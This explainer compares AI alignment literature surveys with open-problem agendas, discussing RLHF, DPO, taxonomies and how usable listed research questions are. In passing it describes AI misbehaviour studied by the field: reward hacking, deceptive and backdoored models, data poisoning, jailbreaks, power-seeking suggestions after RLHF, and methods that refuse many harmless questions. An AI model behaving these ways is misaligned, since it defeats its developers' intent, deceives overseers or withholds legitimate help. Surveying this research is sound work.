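# AI alignment literature surveys and open-problem agendas: what each contains, who uses it, and how it affects views of the field

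## What is a literature survey, and what is an open-problem agenda?

AI alignment is the part of AI research that aims to make AI systems try to do what their developers or users intend. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) remark in *AI Alignment* that the field is hard to enter because its research directions share a goal more than a method. Researchers have responded with long overview papers, mostly of two kinds. A literature survey (or survey) collects and classifies existing work. An open-problem agenda (or agenda) sets out unsolved questions that its authors want others to work on.

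### Terms that both kinds rely on

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) is an agenda about the systems behind chatbots. It defines an aligned system as one that is trying to behave as some human actor intends, with the developer as that actor. A model that tries to give the right drug dose but gets the arithmetic wrong still counts as aligned. A well-aligned model can also be unsafe, because its developer may have bad intentions. Other authors, such as Ji and colleagues, define alignment more broadly to include human values as well as intentions.

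*On the Essence and Prospect*, a survey by Wang, Duan and colleagues, defines alignment formally. Suppose the human H and the system A each have a utility function U, which gives every possible action a number for how desirable it is. Then A is aligned with H if it ranks actions as H does, meaning that for any two actions y₁ and y₂, U_H(y₁) > U_H(y₂) implies U_A(y₁) > U_A(y₂).

The method that comes up most often below is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes as the canonical way to align language models. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps:

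1. People judge the model's outputs, for instance by picking the better of two answers.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. In the version that Wang and colleagues write out, the reward model gives the preferred answer a score r₁ and the rejected one a score r₂, and training lowers the loss −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Putting the preferred answer one point ahead costs 0.31. Putting it one point behind costs 1.31.
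3. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

Developers now use RLHF alongside other methods. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) covers both RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to the human comparisons without a separate reward model. It also describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct, not from human approval.

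Interpretability explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations a network has learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) surveys attempts to use the results to change how a model behaves. Assurance is a wider term, which Anwar and colleagues use for any way of producing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, including interpretability, behavioural tests and a developer's adherence to responsible practices.

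Many papers in the field first appear as preprints, which authors post on a public server before any journal has accepted them and can revise later. Ji and colleagues had posted a fourth version of their preprint by February 2024 and promised to keep updating it. Surveys and agendas can also go through peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper for a journal or conference. Anwar and colleagues published their agenda in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and Wang and colleagues presented their survey at IJCAI, an AI conference with a separate track for surveys.

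### Four tests

A paper's title and self-description don't reliably show whether it is a survey or an agenda. Casper and colleagues say they "survey" open problems, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls itself a "forward-facing review". Four questions distinguish the two kinds better. Nobody in the field has adopted these questions as a standard, and the evidence for them comes from what authors write about their aims, which may differ from how readers use the papers.

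1. What is the unit of organisation? In a survey it is a method, in an agenda a question. Wang and colleagues sort alignment methods by whether they use reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) or adjustments made while the finished model is running. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, go through the stages of managing a risk and collect the unresolved issues at each.
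2. What does the paper claim? A survey author claims that something exists, an agenda author that something is missing. The second claim is harder to check. One citation proves that a method exists, but no citation proves that nobody has solved a problem.
3. What should the reader do next? After a survey, learn the material; Ji and colleagues call theirs beginner-friendly and run a website of tutorials with it. After an agenda, work on a problem, or pay for the work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) names researchers and research funders who want to contribute as its intended readers.
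4. What would make the paper fail? For a survey, an important omission. For an agenda, a badly chosen problem: one that somebody has already solved, that nobody knows how to start on, or that would change little if solved.

Authors' promises about coverage fit the failure test fairly well. Ji and colleagues call their survey "comprehensive" in its subtitle, and Wang and colleagues also use the word for theirs. Agenda authors tend to say their lists are not comprehensive. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes its contents as an "incomplete catalog", and Ziosi and colleagues offer their list as illustrative. They also warn that an area with few listed problems may be so poorly understood that nobody can yet state its problems clearly.

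Critics of agendas also question the choice and framing of problems, which has little to do with whether a reference is missing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) takes three of the five problems that Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, matches each with a real case, and looks for difficulties that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

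A survey can also go wrong by sorting its material badly, even if it leaves nothing out. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a scheme that sorts by mechanism alone, which puts RLHF and RLVR in the same category because both use reinforcement learning. Yet developers use RLHF for alignment and safety and RLVR for reasoning, and the two need very different data.

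### The same technique, described twice

Neither of the following paragraphs comes from a real paper. Both concern RLHF, and their facts come from Wang and colleagues and from Casper and colleagues. The first is written as a survey:

> RLHF trains a language model in three steps. Annotators compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning tunes the language model to score well with the reward model. A later method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, saves the cost of annotators by having a language model compare the answers. Another, DPO, removes the reward model. RLHF generalises fairly well, but its training is unstable and requires at least three large models in memory at once.

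The second is written as an agenda:

> RLHF rewards answers that annotators approve of, including some that are wrong. In one study, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. A model can therefore get more reward by sounding confident. How fast does the gap between approval and correctness grow as tasks get harder? Does a critic model that points out flaws help annotators, or does it mislead them in new ways? A first experiment could train one model on choices annotators made alone and another on choices they made with the critic's help, then compare the number of errors in the two models' summaries.

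The survey paragraph describes the available methods one by one. A student who has read it should be able to explain how DPO differs from RLHF. The agenda paragraph is written for readers who already know the technique. It covers unresolved questions and gives the same student an experiment to run.

The survey paragraph and the agenda paragraph have different weak points. Leaving out DPO would make the survey paragraph seriously incomplete, but it doesn't weaken the agenda paragraph, because DPO learns from the same human comparisons and inherits the same mistakes. RLVR matters more to the agenda paragraph. If the proposed experiment had used school arithmetic, the problem would have been badly chosen, because a program can check the answers and a developer could train on that check without annotators. The question still matters for long summaries, because it is much harder to check automatically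 whether they are faithful and complete.

### A difference of emphasis

Most surveys end with future directions, and most agendas review past work, so few papers are purely one or the other. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) sorts the literature mainly by kind of method, then closes with a chapter on future research, including work on deceptive models and automated alignment. Wang and colleagues go further, and a reader could easily extract a short agenda from their survey. They number seven unsolved challenges near the start and refer back to the numbers when they evaluate methods. For example, they treat RLHF's training cost as a case of challenge three.

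Amodei and colleagues drew on about 170 papers, by the count in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They found a sizable literature on safe exploration (how a system can try new actions without doing serious damage) and reviewed it at length. They found less on reward hacking, where a system earns its reward by a trick that defeats the designer's purpose, so they spent more of that section defining the problem. Ziosi and colleagues follow the same template in each subsection. They explain a part of risk management, describe current practice, discuss what advanced AI changes, and then list open problems.

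Some papers are hybrids that catalogue existing work but organize it under unsolved problems. Casper and colleagues, for example, document RLHF's known flaws as thoroughly as a survey would, and judge whether each could be addressed by better methodology within RLHF or would require a different method. A hybrid can fail as a survey by leaving out a known flaw, and as an agenda by sending researchers after the wrong one.

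### From 2016 to 2026

Surveys of the risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks) go back at least to 2014, but the usual landmark is the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits with turning philosophers' worries into a technical programme. By 2018 there were enough agendas to survey, and Everitt, Lea and Hutter mapped how their problems connect in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). Hendrycks and colleagues drew up a new list of four problem areas in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), partly in response to the first very large models. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, Casper and colleagues published a hybrid of survey and agenda, and two broad surveys appeared, *Large Language Model Alignment* and one by Ji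 and colleagues. Anwar and colleagues published their agenda in 2024. Much of the later work is narrower, including an agenda for mechanistic interpretability in 2025 and, in 2026, a survey of preference-learning methods and a risk-management agenda by Ziosi and colleagues. Governments have also become involved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 and lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It calls itself an "agenda-focused complement" to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which maps existing consensus on risks and practices.

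### Landscape reviews and textbooks

A landscape review is easy to confuse with a literature survey or an open-problem agenda. It is usually a forum post or a website, and it is organised by who is working on what. *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* describes itself as mostly a big index, and an entry in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists researchers next to the idea they are pursuing. (In such titles, "agenda" means a line of research, not a document.) Readers use a landscape review to find a person or a group, so it fails when people have moved on and its entries are out of date.

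A textbook teaches selected material in an order that a learner can follow. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a course text that runs from classical text processing to AI agents, explains RLHF stage by stage, then DPO, and warns that a model can learn to score well with the reward model by giving empty or flattering answers. An alignment survey that covered only those two methods would omit most of its subject, but a textbook can leave out most of the literature on purpose, as long as students learn how RLHF works.

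## What does a comprehensive alignment survey contain?

Ji and colleagues first posted their survey in October 2023 and later published it in *ACM Computing Surveys*. The February 2024 version runs to about sixty pages before the references. In it they sort the field both by what an aligned system should be like and by what researchers do to build one.

### Four objectives, four areas and a cycle

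The four objectives go by the acronym RICE:

- Robustness: the system behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations and under attack. A robust chatbot still refuses a harmful request when a user wraps it in a jailbreak prompt, wording designed to get past the refusal.
- Interpretability: people can understand the system's reasoning, and the system doesn't conceal it.
- Controllability: people can direct the system and step in when they need to, including by shutting it down.
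- Ethicality: the system respects human norms and values, for instance by not showing bias against particular groups.

Much of the survey's breadth comes from including ethicality, which brings in research on fairness, machine ethics and cooperation between AI systems. Under a definition based only on a developer's intentions, a biased chatbot could still count as aligned. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no universal definition of alignment and describe their broad one as an explicit choice.

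The research areas fall under two headings. One is forward alignment, which means training a system to meet a set of requirements, and it covers learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift. Research on feedback is about how to show the system which behaviour is right in a given set of training situations. Research on distribution shift is about whether the system still behaves correctly when the situations change. For example, an agent in the video game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway.

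Backward alignment means gathering evidence about the system, called assurance, and governing its use. Assurance includes safety tests, interpretability tools and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Governance covers the rules and checks that governments, companies and outside auditors apply. Ji and colleagues consider it necessary because assurance can't account for everything that happens in the real world.

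The two halves form a cycle. Developers start with alignment requirements, which specify which properties they want, in which settings, and how to measure them. They train a system to meet the requirements, test and monitor it, and use the results to revise the requirements for the next round of training. For example, if red teamers discover that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests in English but not in Welsh, the developer adds refusal in Welsh to the requirements and trains again. "Backward" is a slightly misleading name, since assurance and governance also happen before and during training.

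This scheme is an alternative to an older division into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the goal or reward designers specify matches what they want, and inner alignment means that the system's behavior matches that specification. Critics complained that people understood the two terms differently, so Ji and colleagues chose categories that correspond to what researchers do. Learning from feedback roughly replaces outer alignment, and learning under distribution shift roughly replaces inner alignment.

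Ji and colleagues admit that problems on either side of the new boundary can also be hard to tell apart. For example, a chatbot trained to be helpful and harmless might give a harmful but very detailed answer. If annotators would have marked that answer down, the chatbot has learned the wrong goal from good rewards and the problem belongs under distribution shift, but if annotators tended to reward detail, the rewards were wrong and the problem belongs under feedback.

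### RLHF in the scheme

Ji and colleagues classify RLHF as a form of policy learning (training the system's behaviour), which they place within learning from feedback, a part of forward alignment, but they discuss its parts separately. Annotators in RLHF supply comparisons, one of the four types of feedback they recognise, along with labels, rewards and demonstrations. They cover the reward model under preference modelling. Their discussion of scalable oversight, which is research on supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge, includes versions of RLHF in which AI systems assist or replace the annotators.

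Splitting the method up this way is useful because some problems affect every method that uses the same part. In an example the survey takes from Casper and colleagues, action A is always worth 1, while action B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of direct comparisons, so a system that learns from comparisons will come to prefer A. Changing the training algorithm wouldn't help as long as the only information is which action won.

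A summary table then lists the primary and secondary objectives of each method. RLHF's primary objectives are controllability and ethicality, and its secondary objective is robustness. Interpretability is not listed as an objective of RLHF. Red teaming's primary objectives are robustness and ethicality, and its secondary objective is controllability.

The circles record what a method aims at, so someone who consulted only the table could conclude that RLHF delivers both ethicality and controllability. The text is much more critical of RLHF. Ji and colleagues write that it blends people's preferences without distinguishing the values behind them, and that it often treats feedback as if it came from a single person. They also cite tests in which RLHF made language models more likely to suggest power-seeking actions. The table also can't help anyone choose between the five governance rows, from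 government regulation to the governance of open-source models, because they all have filled circles for all four objectives.

### Scope, upkeep and open challenges

According to Ji and colleagues, the diversity that makes the field hard to enter is also a strength, because research directions compete with and complement one another. They claim to cover almost all the major research agendas, for experienced readers as well as beginners. The survey is not entirely beginner-friendly, because its explanation of reward hacking starts from the Markov reward process, a mathematical model that a complete beginner is unlikely to know. They promise to keep updating the survey because they worry that frameworks can become outdated within a few years.

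Their main list of unsolved problems comes at the end. The concluding section takes up about 6% of the main text by a rough count, and its three "key challenges" about half of that:

1. Learning human intent from richer information. Imagine an AI system whose proofs a human evaluator accepts or rejects. If a clever false proof can fool the evaluator, a simple verdict rewards persuasiveness as well as soundness. Detailed written feedback or live interaction might help. Language models have already read a great deal about what people want, including that they don't want to be tricked, but Ji and colleagues argue that nothing in reward-model training makes the model interpret feedback in that light.
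2. Building trustworthy tools for assurance. Standard training methods have failed to remove some deceptive behaviours and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). Interpretability researchers struggle with neurons that respond to several concepts and with the size of the models. Here the survey draws on an agenda, citing Anwar and colleagues on how poorly researchers understand jailbreaks and backdoors.
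3. Deciding whose values to use, and how. Developers could consult a representative sample of the world's people, but a third of them had no internet access. An alternative is to build in general principles, such as treating similar moral cases alike.

The section closes with advice to the field, including to keep looking for new problems and to do research that policymakers can use.

These challenges wouldn't make a good agenda as they stand, because each mixes questions with existing proposals and none comes with a first experiment. But Ji and colleagues say more about unsolved problems than the 6% suggests. In the introduction, for example, they call scalable oversight an outstanding challenge, and in the governance chapter they discuss whether developers should release highly capable models openly. A reader who wants a list of open problems has to collect them from the whole survey.

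### Narrower surveys and their categories

Later surveys of language model alignment are narrower and more detailed. Wang and colleagues give a few paragraphs to inference-time alignment, their category for methods that adjust a finished model while it runs. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is entirely about such methods, and groups them by whether they act before, during or after the model generates its answer. "Training-free" is a loose term, since one of the methods it covers, Aligner, involves training a second model to correct the first one's answers.

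*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) starts from the data instead of the training algorithm. It categorizes work by where candidate answers come from, how they are judged, and whether the training signal is a single score, a pair, or a larger group. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) covers work on reasoning and code generation as well as alignment.

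DPO lands in a different place in each scheme:

| Survey | Basis for sorting | Place of DPO | Outside the main scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning or inference-time methods | Supervised fine-tuning | Governance |
| Pan and colleagues | Before, during or after generation | None, because it retrains the model | Methods that retrain the main model |
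| Song | How developers construct preference data | Pairwise training on a fixed set of answers | Details of optimisation algorithms |
| Srivastava and Aggarwal | Reward model, feedback and optimisation strategy | Reinforcement learning techniques | Methods unrelated to reinforcement learning |

The mathematics explains how DPO can count both as reinforcement learning and as supervised fine-tuning. DPO keeps the loss of RLHF's reward model, −log σ(r₁ − r₂), but calculates the scores of the preferred and rejected answers from the language model itself, as

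r = λ log(π / π_ref),

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability under the model before this training, and λ sets how strongly to penalise drift. Take λ = 1. At the start the two models are identical, both scores are 0, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22. The formula for the score comes from the reinforcement learning objective, but the computation is ordinary supervised training. Wang and colleagues choose their category by the computation.

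All four surveys are narrower than the one by Ji and colleagues. None has a main category for governance, and most of their material would go under Ji and colleagues' category of learning from feedback. Training-free methods fit awkwardly even there, because that category is part of forward alignment, which is supposed to mean training.

None of these surveys appears to rest on a systematic selection of papers. In a systematic review, authors state where they searched, which terms they used and why they excluded papers. Wang and colleagues, Song, and Pan and colleagues describe no such procedure, although Pan and colleagues call theirs the first systematic review of its subject. The introductions by Ji and colleagues and by Srivastava and Aggarwal don't describe one either. If a survey omits an alignment method, readers can't tell whether the authors rejected it or never came across it.

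### Can a catalogue show what works?

A catalogue is most useful for putting scattered work into a common vocabulary, so readers can see how methods relate and where nobody has tried anything. Song classifies 41 methods by six features in one large table. Only six keep separate scores for separate aims, such as helpfulness and safety, and none of those six evaluates an answer piece by piece. This looks like a gap that a researcher could fill.

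Song describes Fine-Grained RLHF, a 2023 method that gives individual sentences separate rewards for different attributes, in the text but omits it from the table. The missing entry therefore doesn't indicate a gap in research. Readers can use a catalogue to find such gaps only if it omits little, so it matters in practice how authors select papers.

The main objection to taxonomies is that they can sort methods without showing whether they work. Srivastava and Aggarwal seem to have this in mind when they promise to go "beyond descriptive categorization" and explain mathematically why methods succeed or fail. In Song's table, for example, the 41 methods produce only 18 different rows, and 33 of them have the same entries as at least one other method. DPO, SimPO, ORPO and IPO have identical rows, but a developer would have good reasons to choose one over another. SimPO and ORPO save memory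 because they don't need a copy of the original model for reference. IPO sets a target for the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, whereas DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap and can overfit.

Song explains these differences in the text and adds tables of advice for developers with particular constraints. The advice isn't entirely reliable. For developers with limited computer memory, one table recommends methods that don't need a reference model but includes DPO, which does. A later table gives the same advice but leaves DPO out.

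Wang and colleagues answer the objection by judging whole categories of methods. They judge that supervised fine-tuning needs fewer resources and is more stable than RLHF but generalises less well, and that inference-time methods avoid further training but depend on how well the model follows instructions. They offer no measurements of their own, and other surveyors sometimes disagree. For example, Wang and colleagues say that researchers have yet to investigate whether supervised methods can match RLHF, but Srivastava and Aggarwal report that DPO has matched or beaten RLHF on summarisation and on controlling the sentiment of a text.

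Pan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They compared the default behaviour of one open model, llama2-7b-chat, with its behaviour under one fine-tuning method and one training-free method from each of their three stages. They tested it on 456 harmful requests, 500 adversarial attacks and 753 harmless questions.

| Method | Stage | Safe response to harmful requests | Safe response to attacks | Harmless questions refused |
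|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | None | 99.8% | 37.6% | 5.1% |
| SafeDecoding | Fine-tuning | 100% | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| URIAL | Before generation | 99.3% | 66.6% | 15.9% |
| SCANS | During generation | 99.3% | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| RA-LLM | After generation | 100% | 98.0% | 36.1% |

The plain harmful requests are too easy to separate the methods, since even the worst performers fail on only three of 456. The other two tests are much more informative. RA-LLM and SCANS both stop nearly all the attacks, but RA-LLM also refuses more than a third of the harmless questions, while SCANS refuses fewer than the default model does. The stage at which each method acts doesn't predict this difference.

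The experiment still provides little evidence about the categories. It tested only one method per stage, so it can't show that acting during generation is generally better, and Pan and colleagues list their reliance on a single model as a limitation. They also counted refusals by searching for keywords, which could miss an evasive answer or flag a helpful one. SCANS works by adjusting the model's internal activations, so people who can only send prompts to a closed model couldn't use it.

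## What does an open-problem agenda contain?

The agenda by Anwar and colleagues runs to about a hundred pages before the references, longer than Ji and colleagues' survey, but its structure is simpler. It sets out 18 challenges in making large language models safe and aligned and in proving that they are. Under each challenge, it lists research questions, 214 in all, each intended to be roughly enough work for a dissertation.

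The challenges fall into three groups:

- Scientific understanding (seven challenges): what researchers don't know about how language models work. For example, a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. As long as nobody can explain this ability, it is hard to predict which prompts will get a model past its safeguards.
- Development and deployment methods (six): the weaknesses of current techniques for training, testing, interpreting and securing models.
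- Sociotechnical challenges (five): whose values to build in, misuse, trustworthiness, economic disruption and governance. Governance has 34 questions, far more than any other challenge.

Each challenge is self-contained, so readers can read them in any order. The technical ones assume about as much knowledge as a first-year graduate student has. In their announcement of the agenda on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, David Krueger and Usman Anwar write that they had in mind a first-year PhD student new to the subject.

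### One challenge from start to finish

The eighth challenge, "Pretraining Produces Misaligned Models", is a typical example. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of internet text. It also picks up stereotypes, private information and instructions for illegal activities. Developers try to correct this afterwards with methods such as RLHF, but Anwar and colleagues point to growing evidence that the corrections often aren't robust. They therefore want researchers to look for ways to change pretraining itself.

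Five subsections of background follow this motivation, each describing a line of work and where it falls short. Filtering out harmful text before training is the most obvious idea, but filters based on hand-written rules or narrow classifiers miss a lot, partly because the same passage can be harmful in one context and harmless in another. They also remove too much text that should stay, including a disproportionate amount by and about marginalised groups. Some disturbing text has to stay because a model needs information about slavery and genocide. Anwar and colleagues suggest that researchers also try rewriting harmful passages or adding new text, such as passages about female doctors and male nurses.

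Another subsection is about pretraining with human feedback. In a 2023 experiment, Korbak and colleagues put a marker in front of each sentence to show whether people would be likely to approve of it. The model still learned from the bad sentences, but when using the model, the researchers put the "good" marker at the start of its input. They found it critical to use the feedback throughout pretraining. Yet when Google tried the method on a larger model, PaLM 2, feedback on only a fraction of the documents was enough to reduce toxicity greatly. Anwar and colleagues conclude that researchers don't understand well why the method works or how it scales.

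The challenge ends with a one-paragraph summary and eight questions. One question, which follows directly from the experiments on human feedback, is whether the markers could carry separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness instead of just "good" or "bad". A student who chooses it can build on two earlier experiments and try to explain the discrepancy between them.

The background doesn't replace a survey. For example, it mentions DPO only as something to try during pretraining, and Anwar and colleagues say that they "do not attempt a comprehensive survey of any area".

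### Rules for inclusion

Anwar and colleagues call a challenge foundational if assuring safety and alignment would be very difficult without overcoming it. They prioritize foundational challenges that are unambiguous (by which they mean not speculative), ready for research, and highly relevant to harms from current or forthcoming models.

These rules exclude speculative risks, for which Anwar and colleagues refer readers elsewhere. The agenda also leaves out agent foundations, which is theoretical work on what it means for a system to be an agent, and research on AI systems that could be mathematically proven safe. It covers only language models, not image generators, recommender systems or robots. Krueger and Anwar tell the forum's readers, many of whom care most about threats to humanity's survival, that the agenda doesn't focus on such threats, although they see a growing overlap.

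Deciding which risks are speculative takes judgement. The agenda includes questions about how to detect collusion between AI agents and how to measure an agent's tendency to seek power, so the rule doesn't exclude every risk that sounds futuristic. But it does exclude problems that would appear only in much more capable systems, until such systems seem close. That is reasonable if researchers can solve these problems quickly once they can observe them, but a mistake if the solutions take decades of theoretical work.

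Anwar and colleagues acknowledge other biases. Thirteen of the 18 challenges are fully technical. For the sociotechnical ones, they favoured aspects that research could help with, and their discussion of governance is mostly about the United States, Europe and China. They describe the agenda as the most comprehensive treatment of its subject to date but "not exhaustive". This is a stronger claim than agenda authors usually make, but it covers only the range of problems, not the literature on each.

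After the success of large language models, many people came to believe that important research now requires resources that universities don't have. Anwar and colleagues also wrote the agenda partly to rebut this belief and argue that academics can still contribute a great deal to alignment and safety. They complain that agendas from leading AI companies mostly promote the research each company favours. Krueger and Anwar add that junior safety researchers are crowding into a few topics, such as mechanistic interpretability and jailbreaks, and hope the agenda will draw some of them to neglected problems.

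The questions only partly support the argument about academics. Many need little computing power, but anyone who wants to change pretraining has to pretrain a model, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. One question is whether some way of fine-tuning a finished model could stand in for pretraining, which would let researchers study attacks on pretraining data with less computing power.

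### Earlier agendas were shorter

The 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues has only five problems, all of them about accidents. They sort the problems by what goes wrong, and illustrate them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- The designer specifies the wrong goal. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect), or cover up a mess because its reward depends on not seeing any (reward hacking).
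- The designer can judge the robot's work, but not often enough. The robot has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones without asking about every object (scalable oversight).
- The goal is right, but the robot learns badly. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

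Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments. To study side effects, for example, a researcher could have an agent push a block through a room full of vases whose positions change each time. The first sign of success would be the agent learning to avoid the vases without being told to. A later sign, much harder to achieve, would be the same technique working in completely new applications.

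"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a precise experiment for scalable oversight. An agent learns a task, such as an Atari game, but sees its reward only some of the time. The baseline is an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores every attempt without a visible reward. The ideal is to learn almost as fast as an agent that always sees its reward. Researchers can measure a new method's progress by where its learning speed falls between the two.

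Alignment is only one of four problems on the 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues, alongside robustness, monitoring and systemic safety. Monitoring includes detecting misuse and finding hidden behaviour in models. Systemic safety means using machine learning to make the surroundings of AI systems safer, for instance by defending against cyberattacks. The list thus covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents. GPT-3's surprising ability to do arithmetic that nobody had explicitly taught it was part of the motivation for the list.

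Hendrycks and colleagues divide each problem into smaller ones and give most of these a "Motivation" and some "Directions". Some directions are more specific than others. Researchers could test a tool for finding hidden behaviour by planting some in a model, and the tool would clearly succeed if it found it. To help people work out what they should value, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system that can do philosophy at an expert level, and suggest starting with questions from the philosophy olympiad. A high score would be easy to measure, but it would be weak evidence that anyone should trust the system's views on values.

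From 2016 to 2024, these agendas grew from five problems to 214 questions, while the typical item became less specific. Amodei and colleagues could describe experiments for individual problems because they had so few. Anwar and colleagues put most of the practical detail in background discussion shared by several questions.

### Who should solve it, and why is it still open?

Ziosi and colleagues published their agenda in April 2026, four months before *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They label each problem with the people who should work on it and with one of three reasons why it is open:

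- Lack of consensus: the science isn't settled. For example, researchers can make a model appear to forget dangerous knowledge, but they don't know how to make the change last when someone attacks or retrains the model.
- Misalignment with established risk management: AI developers' practice conflicts with what works in other industries. (This has nothing to do with misaligned AI.) US aviation rules say that a failure which would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, not for how likely it is to cause harm.
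- Shortcomings in implementation: people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well. For instance, few reports of AI incidents lead to any visible corrective action.

Nearly half of the 39 problems are conflicts with established risk management, about a third are shortcomings in implementation, and only about a fifth reflect a lack of consensus. So "open" doesn't always mean that nobody knows the answer. If companies have no duty to report incidents, for example, a law requiring them to do so might achieve more than further experiments.

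The labels for who should work on each problem are less useful. Thirty-six of the 39 include frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most advanced systems), usually with some combination of researchers, regulators, standards bodies and outside evaluators. A university researcher can learn from a label that a problem is partly theirs, but not which part, or whether someone else has to act first.

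Some of the reasons are also debatable. Ziosi and colleagues return to filtering training data and report new evidence that it may keep a model from acquiring complex scientific knowledge but seems not to work for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. They label this a conflict with established risk management, because safety engineers want to know in advance how effective a measure will be. It could equally be labeled a lack of consensus, since engineers can't know how effective filtering will be until researchers work out what it can control.

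Ziosi and colleagues deliberately don't propose solutions, preferring to leave them to people closer to each problem. They also count as problems some issues that organisations will always have to manage and can never declare solved.

### What makes a listed problem usable?

A problem is easiest to start on when it has a clear question, a starting point and a way to recognize success. The Atari experiment has all three. Anwar and colleagues don't claim that every question meets this standard, but it is a fair one for a list meant to help newcomers find a project. The wording of the questions matters because Anwar and colleagues also publish them on a website that gives only a short summary of each challenge.

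The table applies the test to five paraphrased questions. Most of the starting points and signs of success are inferred from the wording rather than proposed by the authors.

| Question | Clear? | Starting point | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of three stages of training is most vulnerable to data poisoning, and why? | Yes | Try the same attack at each stage on a small model | A ranking that holds across models and attacks |
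| Can developers pretrain a model to resist learning a specific harmful task? | Mostly | A 2023 paper on "task-blocking" models, cited in the agenda | Teaching it the task costs far more than teaching an ordinary model |
| Can a model correct itself after agreeing to a harmful request? | Yes | Write the first words of a harmful answer and let the model continue | A single example |
| How should we account for changes in values over time? | No | None | None |
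| What can protect individuals from harmful deepfakes? | Partly | None | None |

The strongest of the five questions is about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to give a model a hidden flaw. It is harder than it looks because a thousand planted examples would be a tiny share of the pretraining text but could be a large share of the data for a later stage. A researcher has to decide whether to keep the number or the share constant, and the ranking may depend on the choice. Complications like this make the question big enough for a dissertation.

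The task-blocking question leaves open how much resistance is enough. Krueger and Anwar explain that the aim is to make retraining the model costly for an attacker, which suggests measuring that cost. The question about self-correction is too narrow, because one model that stops halfway through a harmful answer and refuses to go on would settle it. A better question would be how often models do this and what kind of training makes it more common.

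The question about values doesn't specify whose values, or whether accounting for a change means predicting it, retraining the model, or letting users adjust the model. A researcher could narrow it to how quickly a chatbot's answers fall behind the public's on a questionnaire given to both every year. The deepfake question starts from a clear harm, but possible answers include detection software, new laws, rules for online platforms and support for victims. It would be more usable as a question about one of these, such as whether a legal deadline for removing a fake shortens the time it stays online.

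These five examples vary in quality, but they don't show how many of the 214 questions are weak. The two weakest are both sociotechnical, but their subject isn't what makes them weak. One question in the governance list is how to verify that a developer trained a model only on the data it claims to have used. That question is clear, and researchers could test a method on models whose training data they already know. But five of the 34 governance questions are about the "merits and demerits" of various policies, and a discussion of those could go on indefinitely.

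Anwar and colleagues could reply that they made the questions open-ended on purpose, so that people could approach them from several angles. Such questions suit a doctoral student, who has years to refine one and a supervisor to help. Someone with three months would be better off with a more defined project, such as the experiment in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that tests whether an agent can learn to avoid vases while completing a simple task.

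A very precise measure of success is also risky, because researchers may keep improving their scores after the measure has stopped representing the real problem. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of research on attacks against image classifiers, much of which assumes that the attacker can make only tiny changes to an input. This assumption makes defences easy to compare, but real attackers don't have to follow it. Someone who wants to get malware past a detector has no reason to make it look almost identical to a harmless program.

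## How do the two treat the same subject, and how has each treatment aged?

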